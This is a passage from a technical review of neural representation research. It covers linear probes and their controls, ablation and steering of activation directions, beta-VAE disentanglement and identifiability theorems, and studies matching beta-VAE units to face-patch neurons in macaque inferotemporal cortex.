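| Activations of trained networks, linear | 0.678–0.720 | 0.718–0.739 |

Probes trained on shuffled relation labels scored at about chance. We would expect this of any probe tested on new sketches, so shuffling the labels is more useful for detecting mistakes in the test, such as leaked examples, than for detecting a probe that is too powerful.

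The other controls are more revealing. The score of 0.73 for the status of a sketch is only 0.05 above what networks with random weights reach, because their layers still compute many nonlinear combinations of the input and a linear probe can pick out the useful ones. For relations between shapes, training added 0.174 to 0.220, which is much stronger evidence of learning. Even there, a nonlinear classifier did about as well on the raw coordinates, so training had made the relation recoverable from a weighted sum of the layer's activations.

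### Where an object is and how it is turned

The best-known sensory study of this kind compares areas of the brain. On the traditional view, the route to IT identifies an object and discards where it is. *Explicit information for category-orthogonal object properties increases along the ventral stream* (Hong, Yamins and colleagues, 2016) tested whether IT loses position, size and pose. The team rendered 64 three-dimensional objects from eight categories at random positions, sizes and angles, and paired them at random with unrelated photographs, so a decoder could not use the background to guess the object. This produced 5,760 images. They recorded from V4 and IT in monkeys and fitted linear decoders to each area, and to the pixels and a simulated V1 for comparison.

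Every property they measured was easier to decode from IT than from the earlier stages, and the information decodable from IT reached human levels. The result for position is surprising, since V1 contains an orderly map of the visual field. In *Neural Mechanisms of Recognition Part 2*, a lecture on these experiments, DiCarlo stresses that the decoder had to locate an object against a complex background. A V1 neuron that responds to an edge in one spot does so whether the edge belongs to the object or the background. Knowing where the edges are is therefore not enough to locate the object, much as knowing s and n is not enough for a linear probe to find XOR. The result applies to objects in clutter and need not hold for a lone bar on a grey screen.

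The same pattern appeared in a neural network that the team had trained only to categorise objects. Its top hidden layer gave the best linear readout on every task, including position, size and pose, which the network had never been trained to report. In *Vision CNNs trained to estimate spatial latents learned similar ventral-stream-aligned representations*, Xie, Huang and colleagues (2024) offer a partial explanation of how a feature can become decodable as a by-product of learning something else. They trained image networks on computer-generated scenes to report some properties of an object, such as its distance or category, and varied how much the other properties changed from image to image. When a property that the network did not have to report varied more, the network represented it better instead of becoming invariant to it.

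Decoding one feature well also requires that other features not interfere. If changing an object's colour moves the activation vector partly along the direction for position, a linear readout of position will be wrong whenever the colour changes. *Orthogonal neural representations support perceptual judgments of natural stimuli* reports that, in monkey V4, the direction for an object's position is at right angles to those for several other features, which avoids this error. *Factorized visual representations in the primate visual system and deep neural networks* reports that this separation increases along the monkey visual pathway for both category and position.

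The second premise is harder to defend for ordinary photographs than for rendered scenes. *Representation of Object Depth with the Macaque Inferior Temporal Cortex* describes decoding an object's depth from the image classifier VGG-16 on 465 photographs. Predicted and true depth had a correlation of 0.77. The relation remained after a statistical correction for object size, which rules out the explanation that the probe relied on near objects looking larger. The probe might still have relied on other cues, such as height in the picture or blur.

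Evidence from video models is weaker so far. *Probing the Latent World* (Liu, 2026) examined V-JEPA 2, which learned from over a million hours of video by predicting the latent vectors of hidden regions. Liu assigned each latent vector to one of eight symbols, without labels, and compared how often each symbol occurred in clips of different actions. The actions stood in for the angle of a grasp, the shape of an object and the timing of a movement. Symbol frequencies differed reliably between actions, but the symbols carried only 0.036 to 0.117 bits of information about the action. If the two actions being compared are equally common, a symbol removes at most 12% of the uncertainty about which one the clip shows.

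Liu takes the small differences to mean that the model has found physical structure common to all the actions. A simpler explanation is that eight symbols are too few to preserve what the vectors contain, since V-JEPA 2 distinguishes movements well enough to reach 77.3% accuracy on a standard recognition test. Clips of different actions also differ in their scenery and people, which may account for some of the differences. The baseline was random noise, so the experiment doesn't show whether an untrained network would have produced the same differences. The experiment supports the first premise and leaves the second and third open.

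### Removing a direction and steering along it

To find out whether later layers depend on a decodable feature, one can delete it. If u is a vector of length 1 in the direction of a linear probe's weights, then

h′ = h − (u·h)u

removes everything along that direction and leaves the rest of the activation vector alone. The experimenter feeds h′ to the remaining layers and compares the output with what happens after removing a random direction. A new probe may still find the feature in h′ along some other direction, in which case one removes that too and repeats until probes fail. Yanai Elazar and colleagues named this amnesic probing in 2021 and, as Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, recount, found that a property's probe accuracy need not correlate with its importance to the task. The removal must also be selective, because deleting many directions can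 damage unrelated features and make the output worse for that reason alone.

Steering instead adds a multiple of a direction u to the activation h, giving h′ = h + αu, to test whether the output moves towards the feature. The direction u is often the difference between the average activations of two classes, scaled to length 1.

In the engineering sketches, probes recovered the relation between two shapes much better than the models could name it. Liang and colleagues found that the models scored between 0.028 and 0.344 when asked for the relation, while probes on the same examples scored between 0.683 and 0.725. One model, Mistral-7B, answered "coincident" 99.8% of the time, but correcting for this kind of bias towards particular answers raised the models' scores only to between 0.142 and 0.380. Even at the greatest strength, steering from "no constraint" towards "parallel" produced the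 intended answer in at most 7% of cases, and random directions did about as well.

These failures do not prove that the models cannot use the information. The relation may depend on several directions that change with context, which a single average difference would miss. After light retraining on 400 examples, three of the models scored between 0.637 and 0.699 when asked directly. But retraining can create new features as well as connect old ones to the output, so these scores don't show whether the original models already held the relation in a usable form.

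Another of their experiments could easily be mistaken for evidence that the network uses the information a probe recovers. They corrupted the input for one shape, then restored its original activations at a single layer, and the probe often made the right prediction again. This shows only that information flows from one layer to another. To show that the network uses that information, an intervention must change the network's own output.

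Even when a probe finds a direction that affects a model's output, its weights can be a poor guide to why. Tiwari and colleagues studied a probe for whether a statement is true, in a language model instructed to answer falsely. Earlier experiments had shown that shifting activations along such a direction affects the answers. Tiwari and colleagues broke the direction into components with a sparse autoencoder, which rewrites activations as sums of a few entries from a learned dictionary. They then ranked the components by alignment with the probe and, separately, by how strongly the model's answer responded to small changes in them. Only 12 components appeared in the top 100 of both rankings.

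When Tiwari and colleagues removed components that ranked high on both lists, the model's true-or-false answer reversed for 13 to 27% of statements, depending on how many components they removed. Removing components that ranked high only on the probe's list reversed 6%, and removing random ones reversed 1%. The components from the probe's list had less effect partly because a component contributes to the probe's score in proportion to its alignment multiplied by its activation, so a well-aligned component that is seldom active contributes little. When the team selected components by activation as well as alignment, removing them reversed 17.6% of answers, compared with 6.1% for the best-aligned components.

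Part of the evidence that the brain uses the information a decoder recovers comes from comparing the decoder's errors with people's. Hong's doctoral thesis, *Neural mechanisms underlying core visual perception of objects*, shows that weighted sums of IT responses predict which visual tasks people find hard and which easy. DiCarlo reports a correlation of 0.92 for object recognition, about as high as the agreement between two people, and says that none of the V4 readouts his group tried matched it. The correlation was weaker for judgments of position and pose. Matching errors are better evidence of use than accuracy alone, since a decoder that relied on information the brain ignores would probably do badly on different tasks than people do, but responses from an area that merely mirrored IT would match people's errors just as well.

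Arash Afraz, in DiCarlo's laboratory, therefore trained a monkey to tell male faces from female ones and used light to silence patches of IT about a millimetre across for a fraction of a second. Accuracy fell from 86% to about 84%, and only for faces on the side of the visual field opposite the silenced patch. This shows that the monkey used IT activity to judge the faces, but not that it used the position signals in the same area. DiCarlo would expect a drop this small if the brain, like the decoder, sums over a hundred or more such patches.

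## Disentanglement: separating the causes behind a sensed input

Researchers assume that a few causes, called factors of variation z = (z₁, …, z_d), produced each input x through an unknown process g, so that x = g(z). For a photograph, the factors might include an object's position, its size and the lighting, and g covers everything that happens between the scene and the pixels. A layer is disentangled if each of its coordinates varies with one factor and not with the others. This is stricter than requiring that a linear probe can recover each factor, because a probe can combine units to recover an object's position even when no single unit varies with position.

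*Representation Learning* (2012), an early review, distinguishes disentanglement from invariance. An invariant code leaves out whatever the task doesn't need. When the later tasks are unknown, it is safer to separate as many factors as possible and discard as little as is practical.

Comparing four possible layers in an example with just two factors shows how disentanglement differs from the properties people most often confuse it with. In this example, position p and lighting l vary independently, each as a standard Gaussian (a bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1).

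| Activations | Linear probe recovers both factors exactly | Units statistically independent | Layer invariant to lighting | Disentangled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p and l | yes | yes | no | yes |
| (p + l)/√2 and (l − p)/√2 | yes | yes | no | no |
| p³ and l | no | yes | no | yes |
| p alone | no | only one unit | yes | no, lighting is lost |

The layer with p³ encodes position nonlinearly, so a linear probe recovers position only approximately, but no unit mixes position and lighting. The layer with (p + l)/√2 is more troublesome because both factors are linearly decodable and its units are independent, yet both units change whenever the object moves or the light changes.

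### The beta-VAE

Most methods for learning disentangled codes without labels modify the variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it. For each latent coordinate j, the encoder outputs a mean μⱼ and a standard deviation σⱼ. The network draws a random value from that bell curve, and the decoder reconstructs the image from the values drawn. Irina Higgins and colleagues at DeepMind proposed the beta-VAE in 2017. Its training maximises

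E[log p(x|z)] − β · KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z)).

The first term measures reconstruction as the log probability that the decoder assigns to the original image. The second term is a penalty, the KL divergence, which measures how far the encoder's bell curves q(z|x) are from a fixed prior p(z). The coordinates of this prior are independent standard Gaussians. Setting β to 1 gives the ordinary VAE.

For bell curves, the penalty in nats (a nat is about 1.44 bits) is

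KL = ½ Σⱼ (μⱼ² + σⱼ² − ln σⱼ² − 1).

A coordinate with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 for every image incurs no penalty, but it conveys no information, since the decoder receives pure noise. For the coordinate to carry information, its mean has to change with the image and its standard deviation has to shrink. If the standard deviation is 0.1 and the coordinate's values are spread over all images as in the prior, the average penalty is ln(1/0.1) = 2.3 nats per image before weighting by β. With β = 4, the coordinate must therefore improve reconstruction by 9.2 nats to be worth keeping. A coordinate that encodes the position of a large object easily does this, because putting the object in the wrong place gets many pixels wrong. One that encodes a cat's whiskers may not improve reconstruction enough, in which case it reverts to noise and the whiskers blur.

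The average penalty has two parts, which Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2020), in *A Sober Look at the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, write as

E[KL(q(z|x) ‖ p(z))] = I(x;z) + KL(q(z) ‖ p(z)),

where q(z) is the distribution of codes over all images. I(x;z) is the mutual information between image and code, so raising β directly reduces how much detail the code can hold. The other part is smallest when the coordinates are independent of each other, as in the prior. Two later variants, FactorVAE and β-TCVAE, therefore leave β at 1 and add a separate penalty on dependence between coordinates, to avoid paying for separation with detail.

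Independent coordinates don't necessarily match the factors, although all these methods use independence as a sign that they do. If p and l are independent Gaussian factors with equal variance, then (p + l)/√2 and (l − p)/√2 are also independent, even though each mixes both factors.

### Why unlabelled data cannot decide

Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2019), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations*, turned this difficulty into a theorem. The example of position and lighting contains the core of it. Rotate the two factors by 45 degrees:

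u = (p + l)/√2, v = (l − p)/√2.

The density of (p, l) is (1/2π) exp(−(p² + l²)/2), which depends only on the distance from the origin. Expanding the squares gives u² + v² = p² + l², and a rotation leaves areas unchanged, so the density of (u, v) is (1/2π) exp(−(u² + v²)/2). So u and v are also independent standard Gaussians.

Two worlds with different causes can produce the same images. One draws p and l and renders the image g(p, l). The other draws u and v as its causes and renders g((u − v)/√2, (u + v)/√2). In the second world, raising either cause brightens the scene, but raising u also moves the object to the right, while raising v moves it to the left. Every image is exactly as common in one world as in the other, so a training method that receives only images has no basis for returning a different encoder for each, however many images it gets. An encoder that outputs p and l is disentangled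 for the first world but mixes the causes of the second, where an increase of 1 in p raises u by 0.71 and lowers v by 0.71.

The general theorem applies to any two or more independent factors with a joint density p(z) = ∏ p(zᵢ). For each such density, there are infinitely many one-to-one maps f from the latent space to itself such that f(z) has the same distribution as z, but every coordinate of f(z) depends on every coordinate of z almost everywhere (∂fᵢ/∂zⱼ ≠ 0 for all i and j). When the factors are not Gaussian, one can build such a map by stretching each factor into a Gaussian, rotating, and undoing the stretch. Aapo Hyvärinen and Petteri Pajunen published a closely related result in 1999.

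Nobody would call "rightward and brighter" a basic cause, but the preference for position and lighting has to come from something other than the distribution of images, perhaps the architecture, the loss or some extra information. Locatello and colleagues conclude that such biases are necessary and must suit the data. They leave open the possibility of learning disentangled codes, because the theorem allows g to be any process at all, and real scenes may have more structure.

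### Twelve thousand trained networks

To test whether existing methods had suitable biases, the same team trained six VAE variants, including the beta-VAE, on seven sets of images. They used six penalty strengths and 50 random seeds for each combination, producing more than 12,000 networks. All had the same architecture and ten latent coordinates. The images were simple pictures of shapes, cars and toys, some with a patch of Munch's *The Scream* as background. Since the true factors were known, the team could score each network using labels withheld during training.

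They used six scores. For the beta-VAE score, one takes batches of images in which one factor stays fixed while the others vary, and measures how well a linear classifier identifies the fixed factor from the latent coordinates. The mutual information gap (MIG) takes the two coordinates that carry the most information about a factor and computes

(I(factor; best coordinate) − I(factor; second-best coordinate)) / H(factor).

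Suppose position takes 32 equally common values, so its entropy is 5 bits. If the best coordinate carries 4 bits about it and the next best carries 1 bit, the gap is (4 − 1)/5 = 0.6. The gap is 0 for the factors rotated by 45 degrees, because both coordinates carry the same amount of information. But it is also 0 if a network stores an angle as its sine and cosine, even though neither coordinate mixes the angle with anything else. So a small gap can mean that a coordinate combines factors (poor modularity) or only that a factor is spread across several coordinates (poor compactness). Researchers disagree about whether disentanglement requires compactness.

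The choice of method explained 37% of the variance in scores on average, and method and penalty strength together explained 59%. The remaining 41% came from the random seed, which sets a network's starting weights among other things. A lucky run with a poor setting often beat an unlucky run with a good one.

This matters more because the team found no reliable way to identify the good runs without labels. Neither reconstruction error nor the KL penalty consistently tracked the disentanglement scores. The team also chose the method and penalty strength that did best on labelled images, then compared a new run using those settings with a randomly chosen network. When tested on the same images and score used to choose the settings, the new run did at least as well in 80.7% of trials. This fell to 59.3% with the same score but different images, and to 54.9%, little better than chance, when both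 changed.

Networks with higher disentanglement scores did not reliably need fewer examples to learn a later task either. Locatello and colleagues warn against drawing strong conclusions from this, since few of their networks were well disentangled. The evidence on random seeds and model selection is much stronger, though it applies to VAE variants trained on small, artificial images.

### Why beta-VAEs succeed as often as they do

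Even so, these methods sometimes find the right axes, which an independent prior can't explain. *Unsupervised Disentanglement Without Compromises* (Simon, Frossard and De Vleeschouwer, 2026) attributes much of this to the form of the encoder's output, which gives each coordinate its own standard deviation but can't represent correlations between the coordinates' errors.

Suppose an image determines position to within a standard deviation of 0.1 and lighting to within 0.5. On a plot of the two coordinates, this uncertainty is an ellipse aligned with the axes, and the average penalty is ln(1/0.1) + ln(1/0.5), or about 3 nats. Rotating the coordinates by 45 degrees tilts the ellipse. The encoder cannot represent a tilted ellipse, so it has to use a circle small enough to keep the reconstruction accurate, with a standard deviation of about 0.14. This raises the penalty to about 4 nats, so training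 favours the original axes. If the image determines both factors equally well, the ellipse is already a circle and training has no preference.

To test this explanation, Simon and colleagues gave a beta-VAE a more flexible encoder that can express such correlations, and changed nothing else. Over ten seeds, the average mutual information gap fell from 0.107 to 0.044 on pictures of flat shapes, and from 0.228 to 0.062 on pictures of coloured solids in a room. The flexible encoder should match the independent prior at least as well as the original, so the drop is good evidence that independence alone does not produce the separation. In *Symmetry-Based Representations for Artificial and Biological General Intelligence*, Higgins, Racanière and Rezende (2022) agree that the methods rely on implicit biases of this kind, and add that the methods struggle to scale. They also review a match between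 beta-VAE units and single neurons in monkeys.

### What restores identifiability

A factor is identifiable if the data and the stated assumptions determine it, up to harmless changes such as reordering the factors. Recent theorems show that factors become identifiable with added information about how scenes change or how factors act on the input.

A single photograph gives no sign of which changes in the world are basic, but a pair of related photographs may. Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero (2026), in *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?*, analysed a joint-embedding method that brings together the vectors of two views, such as successive video frames, while keeping the overall distribution of vectors Gaussian. They assumed that the factors are independent standard Gaussians and that each changes between views by

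z′ = ρz + √(1 − ρ²) η,

where η is fresh Gaussian noise and ρ, a number between 0 and 1, is the correlation between the views. They proved that the best possible encoder outputs h = Qz, where Q is a rotation, possibly with a reflection.

The proof relies on curved functions of a Gaussian factor being less correlated between the two views than the factor itself. Any such function can be split into a linear part, a quadratic part, a cubic part and so on. If the factor has a correlation of ρ between the two views, the part of degree k has a correlation of ρᵏ. With ρ = 0.9, this is 0.9 for the linear part, 0.81 for the quadratic and 0.73 for the cubic. An encoder that adds any curvature therefore puts the two views further apart than they need to be.

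This rules out curved distortions but not the 45-degree rotation, so the theorem guarantees linear decodability but not disentanglement. Its assumptions also fit natural scenes only partly. Small random changes describe many things reasonably well over a fraction of a second. Klindt and colleagues argue that factors which add up many small influences tend to be Gaussian, but a lamp is either on or off, and the picture's frame limits where an object can be. They also proved that, among worlds with independent factors, stable statistics and additive noise, only Gaussian ones guarantee linear recovery. The theorem also assumes the same ρ for every factor, whereas in most videos the lighting persists much longer than the position of a moving object.

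*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) proves similar recovery, up to a linear map and a shift, for a wider family of self-supervised methods that predict later latent states. All such results depend on where the views come from. Engineers who create the second view by altering the first can design the alterations to meet a theorem's conditions. When both views come from the world, as with an animal's two eyes, the conditions are hypotheses that researchers have to defend case by case, as *From Common Information to Canonical Correlation Analysis and Beyond* (2026) stresses.

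The remaining rotation can matter in practice. In an example from *DSReg* (Zheng, Klindt and colleagues, 2026), a robot's latent coordinate mixes the position of a cup with that of a knife, so changing it to move the cup also moves the knife. DSReg removes the rotation by using each factor's footprint, which is the set of input variables the factor can affect. Suppose position affects 100 pixels, and lighting affects 1,000 pixels that include those 100. That makes 1,100 links between factors and pixels. After a 45-degree rotation, both coordinates affect all 1,000 pixels, which makes 2,000 links. DSReg therefore searches for the rotation of a trained encoder's output that has the fewest links. Zheng and colleagues proved that this recovers every factor, up to order and sign, if the encoder's output is already a rotation of the true factors, no two factors have the same footprint, and the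 factors' effects do not systematically cancel.

On some rendered images, DSReg did as well as a rotation fitted to the true labels, but all the tests used simulated or rendered data. Zheng and colleagues suggest that the real world might not produce identical footprints. That seems optimistic for raw pixels. If an object can appear anywhere in the picture, its colour and horizontal position can both affect any pixel, so their footprints coincide. Preprocessing the image might separate them, but success would depend on choosing the right preprocessing.

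Simon and colleagues do without paired views, and they also allow correlated factors. They require small changes in two factors to alter the input in perpendicular directions:

(∂g/∂zᵢ) · (∂g/∂zⱼ) = 0 for i ≠ j.

They also require every combination of factor values to be possible, however rare. Altitude and temperature are correlated, for example, but they can vary separately, as in a heated room on a mountain. A ball on a rectangular field shows why this second condition is needed. One can describe its position by x and y or by distance and direction from the centre, and in either pair, changing one value moves the ball at right angles to changing the other. But only x and y meet the second condition, because every x can occur with every y. Not every distance is possible in every direction, since the ball can roll further towards a corner than towards the nearest side.

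With further technical conditions, such as a smooth and invertible g, these two requirements make the factors identifiable up to order and a separate rescaling of each. In simulations, networks trained with the perpendicularity constraint often came close to full recovery, while networks without it failed. The constrained networks did about as well with dependent factors as with independent ones. This identifiability result is compatible with the impossibility theorem, although Simon and colleagues present it as a challenge, because their proof restricts g in ways the theorem does not.

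Natural inputs satisfy the perpendicularity condition only in some cases. Speaking louder and moving closer both raise the amplitude of a voice at the listener's ear, so these two factors change the input in nearly the same direction. g is not invertible when one object hides another, because the hidden object does not affect the image.

*Mechanistic Independence* (Matthes, Han and Shen, 2025) brings together several conditions on how factors act, all of which can hold even when the factors are correlated. The strictest requires each factor to affect its own set of pixels. A looser version lets the sets overlap as long as no set contains another, which allows for some shadows, reflections and partial occlusion. These conditions suit separate objects in a scene much better than the colour and texture of a single object.

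Researchers can rarely check any of these assumptions, since nobody observes the true factors behind a natural image. Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) find in *Diverse Dictionary Learning* that one can still recover groups of factors under weaker assumptions. For instance, if a camera and a microphone record the same scene, one could separate the factors that affect both recordings from those that affect only one, though the factors within a group might remain mixed. For natural sensory data, this may be a more realistic goal than recovering every factor.

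### Factors as transformations

So far the factors have been variables that someone listed in advance. *Towards a Definition of Disentangled Representations* (Higgins, Amos and colleagues, 2018) instead defines them through symmetry transformations, which are changes that leave some properties, such as an object's identity, unchanged. These transformations form a group, meaning that they can be combined and undone.

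Let f be the map from states of the world w to activation vectors, and suppose that the group G splits into subgroups G₁ × … × Gₙ whose transformations do not interfere with each other. A representation is disentangled with respect to this split if it meets two conditions:

1. Each transformation of the world has a matching transformation of the latent space, so that f(g·w) = g·f(w), where g now stands for a transformation. This property is called equivariance.
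2. The latent space divides into subspaces Z₁, …, Zₙ, and the transformations in Gᵢ change only Zᵢ.

Higgins and colleagues give the example of an object on an N by N grid that can move sideways, move up or down, or change hue. All three properties wrap around, so a step off the right edge brings the object back on the left. One disentangled code stores each property as a point on a circle. The horizontal position x, for example, becomes cos(2πx/N) and sin(2πx/N). A step to the right rotates this point by 360/N degrees and leaves the other four numbers unchanged. Under the definition, a single property can therefore occupy two coordinates. When they trained a VAE variant on such a world, it gave each property its own coordinate but laid the positions out along a line, so the code did not preserve the wrapping.

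The definition also implies that no code can separate certain factors. A book turned 90 degrees about a horizontal axis and then 90 degrees about a vertical one ends up in a different pose than if the turns are made in the opposite order. Because the order matters, a network cannot give rotation about each of the three axes its own subspace. It can still keep rotation as a whole separate from colour.

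The definition does not specify which split to use. "Rightward and brighter" and "leftward and brighter" are also transformations that can be applied in either order, and together they produce every change of position and lighting. The code rotated by 45 degrees is disentangled with respect to that split. Higgins and colleagues accept that a group can have unnatural splits, and suggest that an agent could discover the natural ones by acting on the world. For example, an animal that pushes a stone sees its position change while the light stays the same. *Symmetry-Based Disentangled Representation Learning requires Interaction with Environments* (2019) makes the stronger claim that such interaction is necessary. Infants may have some of the right data even before they can push things, since Higgins and colleagues report that smooth transformations of single objects dominate infants' early visual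 experience.

Correlated factors, such as age and grey hair, are harder to separate. Suppose that in a set of portraits age a and greyness h, both scaled to a variance of 1, have a correlation of 0.8. If a layer has one unit for each factor, those units are strongly correlated too, so a penalty on dependence between units counts against it. The penalty would favour units proportional to a + h and a − h, which are uncorrelated but mix the two factors. *On Disentangled Representations Learned From Correlated Data* (2020) describes a similar risk for foot length and body height, which a network may merge into a single "size" factor. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* (2021) shows that no encoder can put correlated factors into independent subspaces, even when training supplies the true values of both.

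The symmetry-based definition works better here because it does not depend on how often each combination occurs. Dyeing someone's hair changes h but not a, and one can imagine making a person ten years older with the same hair. These two changes give the same result in either order, so a layer with one unit for age and one for greyness is disentangled however strong the correlation. But the definition requires grey-haired six-year-olds to be possible, because otherwise the transformations could not apply to everyone.

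It also requires deciding what ageing is. If ageing means the natural passing of time, with hair greying by an amount k per year, then ageing by t years changes a to a + t and h to h + kt. The coordinates that separate ageing from dyeing are then a and h − ka. The second unit now measures how grey someone's hair is for their age, rather than how grey it is overall. Both this code and the original (a, h) meet the definition, each with respect to its own split.

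Dependent factors also make a trained network harder to test, because each part of a disentangled code then carries information about the others, as *Rethinking Disentanglement under Dependent Factors of Variation* (2024) points out. A probe for age will succeed on the unit for grey hair even if the encoder is perfect. *Disentanglement and Generalization Under Correlation Shifts* proposes conditional independence as the standard instead. For the grey-hair unit, this means comparing people whose hair is equally grey and checking that the unit does not vary with their age. As with the apples' ripeness and colour, the data must include exceptions, such as people who went grey at 25.

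## Single neurons, directions and sparse features: what the unit of the code is

A linear probe can combine every unit in a layer, while a disentangled layer has a separate coordinate for each factor. A feature might therefore be carried by one unit or by a combination of units, and the combinations can take different forms. Suppose a layer encodes whether a face is smiling. One unit might do this alone, so an experimenter could track the smile by recording only that unit. Smiling might instead be a direction, such as 0.6 times the first unit plus 0.8 times the second, with no single unit having a special role. Or it might be one entry in a dictionary that contains more directions than the layer has units, with only a few entries active for any one picture.

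### Whether the axes matter

Rotating a latent space mixes its coordinates, as in the example of position and lighting, without changing what a linear probe can recover. *Convex Efficient Coding* (2026) points out that rotating the activity of a population of neurons would scramble their tuning curves but leave the similarity between stimuli unchanged. If the brain's axes were arbitrary in this sense, a single neuron's tuning would have little to do with its function.

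The nonlinearity makes some axes more useful to a network than others, an idea that *Identifying Interpretable Visual Features in Artificial and Biological Neural Systems* (2023) discusses as the "privileged basis". The nonlinearity replaces negative totals with zero in each unit separately, so the point (1, −1) becomes (1, 0). If we first rotate the point by 45 degrees, it becomes (1.41, 0), which the nonlinearity doesn't change, and rotating back gives (1, −1) again. Rotating the axes therefore changes what the layer computes.

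In experiments, a network's units are a slightly better guide to the code than random directions, but some other directions are better still. According to *Soft Matching Distance* (2023), the units of separately trained image networks match one another better than chance, even when the networks differ in architecture or training images. De Varda, D'Elia and colleagues (2026), in *Partially canonical axes in large language model representations*, describe a similar finding by Meenakshi Khosla and colleagues for vision and hearing networks and for sensory cortex, and they apply the same test to 12 language models. For each unit of a target system, they used some sentences to find the model's most correlated unit and other sentences to measure the correlation. Then they replaced the model's units with randomly rotated axes and repeated the search. Between language models, the average correlation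 fell from 0.27 to 0.25, and it fell in all 12 pairs. When the targets were fMRI voxels in people reading, it fell from 0.065 to 0.054 in one experiment and from 0.071 to 0.052 in another. But the best rotation they could find did much better than the original units.

### Single neurons in a face area

Neurons match latent coordinates more closely in the anterior medial face patch (AM), a small region of the macaque inferior temporal (IT) cortex whose cells respond mainly to faces. Earlier experiments found that these cells follow an axis code, which *Temporal multiplexing of perception and memory codes in IT cortex* writes as r = c·f + c₀. The cell's response is r, f lists the shape and appearance measurements of a face, c is the cell's preferred direction in that space, and c₀ is a constant. The response is based on a weighted sum of the measurements, but the weights can mix any number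 of facial properties.

Higgins, Chang and colleagues tested whether the cells' directions match the coordinates that a beta-VAE learns (*Unsupervised deep learning identifies semantic disentanglement in single inferotemporal face patch neurons*, 2021). They reused recordings of 159 AM neurons from two macaques viewing 2,100 photographs of faces, and trained 400 beta-VAEs on mirror images of the same photographs, using ten random seeds for each of 40 values of β. Because seeds matter so much, they needed to pick good networks without labels. They assumed that well-disentangled networks converge on the same coordinates, so they kept the 51 that agreed best with networks trained from other seeds.

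To score the match, they predicted each neuron's response from the latent units by lasso regression, a method that sets weak weights to zero. Let pᵢⱼ be the share of neuron j's total weight that falls on unit i, and let D be the number of units. The alignment score is

C = Σⱼ ρⱼ (1 − Hⱼ), with Hⱼ = −Σᵢ pᵢⱼ log_D pᵢⱼ,

where ρⱼ is neuron j's share of the weight in the whole regression. If all of a neuron's weight falls on one unit, Hⱼ is 0 and the bracket equals 1. With ten units, an even split between two of them gives 1 − log₁₀ 2 = 0.70, and an even spread over all ten gives 0. The score measures how concentrated the weights are, and it ignores how much of the response they explain. A neuron that the model can't predict at all has no weight and so doesn't lower the score.

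To estimate a ceiling for the models' scores, Higgins and colleagues drew random subsets of up to 50 neurons and scored them against all 159 as if they were model units. These subsets did not reach a perfect score of 1, because several neurons in the population often have similar preferences. The beta-VAEs' scores did not differ reliably from those of the subsets. Across all 400 networks, those that were better disentangled also tended to align better with the neurons, with a correlation of 0.96.

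They then replaced the neurons with artificial ones, each a weighted average of all 159 with random positive weights. The beta-VAEs' scores fell almost to those of a random baseline, which suggests that the models' units match real neurons rather than arbitrary mixtures. But averages with positive weights resemble each other, so two artificial neurons would have a correlation of about 0.64 even if all the original neurons were uncorrelated. Some of the fall may therefore come from this loss of variety rather than the change of axes, and a pure rotation would have been a cleaner test.

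None of the other models aligned as well. They included an ordinary autoencoder, a VAE with β = 1, principal and independent component analysis, a classifier with the same encoder, and VGG-Face, a much larger network trained to tell 2,622 people apart. The most demanding comparison was with the active appearance model, which researchers build by hand from 80 landmarks on each face and from the face's texture after warping it to an average shape. Earlier work had needed about six of its units to explain a typical AM neuron. As a whole, though, it explained more of the population's activity than the beta-VAE did. The beta-VAE had found only some of the dimensions on which faces vary, which Higgins and colleagues attribute to the small training set.

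Their last test reconstructed 62 faces that the networks had not trained on. Using responses to the other faces, they paired each latent unit with one neuron and fitted a line to predict the unit's value from the neuron's response. They then fed the predicted values into the beta-VAE's decoder, and 12 neurons were enough to produce recognisable faces. The ordinary autoencoder needed 30 neurons, and 300 human judges rated its reconstructions worse. The VAE needed 27, and its reconstructions were about as good as the beta-VAE's. A decoder trained on faces will turn almost any 12 numbers into something face-like, so the relevant evidence is how closely each reconstruction resembles the face the monkey saw. In this test, single neurons predicted the beta-VAE's latent values more accurately than those of any rival model.

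### Does the brain disentangle?

Higgins and colleagues conclude that disentangling may be a plausible learning objective for the visual system. This follows only if the beta-VAE's units correspond to real factors of variation, the match between units and neurons extends beyond the neurons and pictures tested, and a pressure to disentangle produced that match.

The evidence that the units capture real factors is indirect. Higgins and colleagues showed 300 people how a face changed as one unit varied, and asked them to choose among 17 descriptions. On average, 32% agreed on a description, compared with 12% expected by chance. Agreement ranged from 11% for the least clear unit to 71% for the clearest. People often split between related properties, such as age and hair density, which may mean that the unit mixed them or that the labels overlap.

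The experimenters kept only strongly face-selective neurons and used only frontal photographs with normal lighting and no strong expressions. A neuron that responds to face width in these photographs might also respond to head angle, but the data could not show this.

Recordings with other objects show that these cells' code depends on the stimulus. Shi, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *Rapid concerted switching of the neural code in the inferotemporal cortex*, showed macaques more than a thousand faces and 1,392 other objects, and computed each cell's preferred direction separately for the two sets. The directions for objects all pointed towards the region of object space where faces lie, while those for faces varied widely. For faces, the direction also changed with time. In a neighbouring face patch, it first agreed with the object direction, then reversed in the main dimensions of object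 space about 100 milliseconds after the picture appeared. AM cells changed in much the same way slightly later, and 57% of them clearly reversed. A decoder fitted to early responses failed completely on late ones. Higgins and colleagues had counted spikes from 50 to 350 milliseconds, a window that includes both codes. The match they found may describe the later code, which distinguishes faces, but it can't be a fixed property of each neuron's code.

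Even a perfect match would not show what caused it, because other pressures can align neurons with factors. In *Disentanglement with Biological Constraints*, Whittington, Dorrell and colleagues (2022) derive the alignment from the facts that firing rates cannot be negative and that activity uses energy. Suppose position p and lighting l vary independently and evenly between −1 and 1. A neuron that encodes p alone needs a baseline of 1 to keep its activity from going negative. A neuron that encodes (p + l)/√2 needs a baseline of 1.41, because both factors can be at their lowest at once. The average squared activity, which serves as the measure of energy, is the variance (1/3 in both cases) plus the square of the baseline. It is 1.33 for the neuron with one factor and 2.33 for the mixed one, so a population of mixed neurons uses more energy to encode the same information.

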